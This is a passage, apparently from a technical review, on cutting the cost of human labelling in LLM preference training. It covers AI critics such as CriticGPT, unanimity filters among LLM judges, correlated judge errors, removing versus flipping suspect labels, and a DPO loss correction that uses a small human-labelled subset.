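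$\hat F$ depends on TinyV's accuracy, but people could recheck the 100 rejections instead. That would take about eight hours and could correct the training signal for every response, if the false alarms are roughly random and their rate doesn't change much during training.

Models can also help the person who reads the queue. In 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code from ChatGPT. It caught many bugs that people missed, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, and disproving each of these takes a reviewer time. OpenAI's researchers could adjust the search for critiques to get more real bugs along with more invented ones, or fewer of both. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than the model alone, while catching a similar number of real ones.

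In the later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics seldom objected to correct programs, but they helped only some of the judges. Those judges were all language models, so human reviewers may respond differently to a critic.

### When several labelers agree

Another way to use fewer human labels is to have several models label each pair and keep only the unanimous labels. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used this filter in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* to build training data for a reward model that scores grammar corrections. Three LLM judges chose the better of two corrections of a sentence, and the researchers discarded any pair the judges disagreed on.

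To test the filter, four people judged 50 of the unanimous pairs and 50 of the split ones. At least three of the four agreed on the better correction in 31 unanimous pairs and 19 split ones. The unanimous labels matched this consensus in 24 of 31 cases (77.4%), and the majority labels on split pairs matched it in 11 of 19 (57.9%). With so few pairs, this difference in accuracy could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that people reached a consensus more often on the unanimous pairs (p = 0.027).

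Having people review the 50 split pairs would have corrected about as many labels as having them review the 50 unanimous ones, so a developer would have gained little by choosing the split pairs. The human consensus differed from the label on eight of the split pairs and seven of the unanimous ones. People also tended to disagree on the pairs where the models disagreed, and four human votes on such a pair often produced no clear answer.

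Unanimity is only strong evidence if the labelers tend to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges and averaged the results, which gave a $\bar\phi$ of 0.391. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is then

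$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Together, five of these judges were worth 1.96 votes on average. Adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, barely more than the 71.8% of its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. That advantage is hard to use because a developer has to know which judge is best, and the best judge varied. Qwen3-32B came first on one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

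All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare. Disagreement was still a useful warning in this experiment, since people reviewing the 681 disputed questions would have seen 251 of the panel's 280 errors. They would not have seen the 29 unanimous errors, and another similar judge would probably have made many of the same mistakes. A random sample of 50 unanimous answers would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of these errors.

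Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli drew a third of the questions from those on which the 100 people disagreed most, so the majority answer may have been only slightly more popular than the one the judges chose. But the judges' errors were also strongly correlated on RewardBench, where they chose between two responses and the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent votes.

### Removing or flipping suspect labels

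Developers can also use models to find labels that look wrong, then correct or discard them without asking a person. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data. Ten of these come from five ways of finding suspect pairs, each used once to remove the pairs and once to flip their labels. They cleaned four public datasets with each method, trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and scored the trained models' responses with a separate reward model. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method led to a higher average score than no cleaning.

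| How the method finds suspect pairs | Improved by removing | Improved by flipping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Reward models trained on the same dataset give the chosen response the smallest lead | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All six public reward models prefer the rejected response | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| More than half of the six prefer it | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
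| The prompt helps a model predict one response much more than the other | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Removing pairs scored higher than flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This is surprising if most of the suspect labels were wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 suspect labels are wrong. Flipping all 100 leaves 60 right and 40 wrong, which should help a little if the errors are random, while removing them leaves nothing to learn from those pairs.

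One possible explanation is that the errors left after flipping are not random, because they reflect the preferences of the model that chose which labels to flip. Another is that most of the suspect labels were already correct. Comparing the trained models can't show which explanation is right, but having people read 100 suspect pairs from a dataset would show whether flipping is likely to correct more labels than it spoils.

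Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing the pairs that more than half of the six reward models disputed raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5. Removing only the subset that all six disputed lowered it to 3.3. A method that ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts improved the score on three of the four datasets, so part of the benefit of cleaning may come from selecting better prompts.

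### Correcting many labels with a few

Instead of deciding which labels to remove, Xia and colleagues use a small set of human labels to correct the training loss for the whole dataset. Suppose $N$ pairs have only an AI label $\widehat{Z}$, while $n$ pairs have both an AI label and a human label $Z$. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss on one pair. If both sets of responses come from the same model, the corrected loss is

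$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell(\widehat{Z}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} \big[\ell(Z_i) - \ell(\widehat{Z}_i)\big]$$

A pair adds nothing to the second sum when its two labels agree. When they disagree, the sum removes the loss for the AI label and adds the loss for the human one. Because $n$ is smaller than $N$, each correction has more weight than an ordinary pair and represents similar errors among the pairs nobody checked.

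In two of their experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the human labels in a dataset to imitate AI labels, then restored the original labels for a random 20% of the pairs. In a third, a weak language model supplied the AI labels and a stronger one took the place of the human annotators. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's responses in each experiment.

| Task and source of the wrong labels | All labels treated alike | With the correction | All labels true |
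|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered about 90% of the loss from random flips but only 60% of the loss from the weak model's labels. The weak model's errors are the more realistic test because random flips aren't biased toward any feature. In that experiment, though, the stronger model both supplied the reference labels and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

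This method can conflict with the other uses of a review budget. The AI labels will be wrong more often on pairs that look suspicious than on the rest, so if people label only the suspicious pairs, the correction will be too strong. The developer then needs either a separate random sample or weights that account for how the pairs were chosen.

Xia and colleagues compared this method with training on the uncorrected mixture and with training on entirely correct labels, but not with training on the human-labeled fifth alone, which would show how much the AI labels contribute. In evaluations, Choi and colleagues found that using human labels to calibrate a judge was usually less efficient than using them directly, and the same could be true in training.
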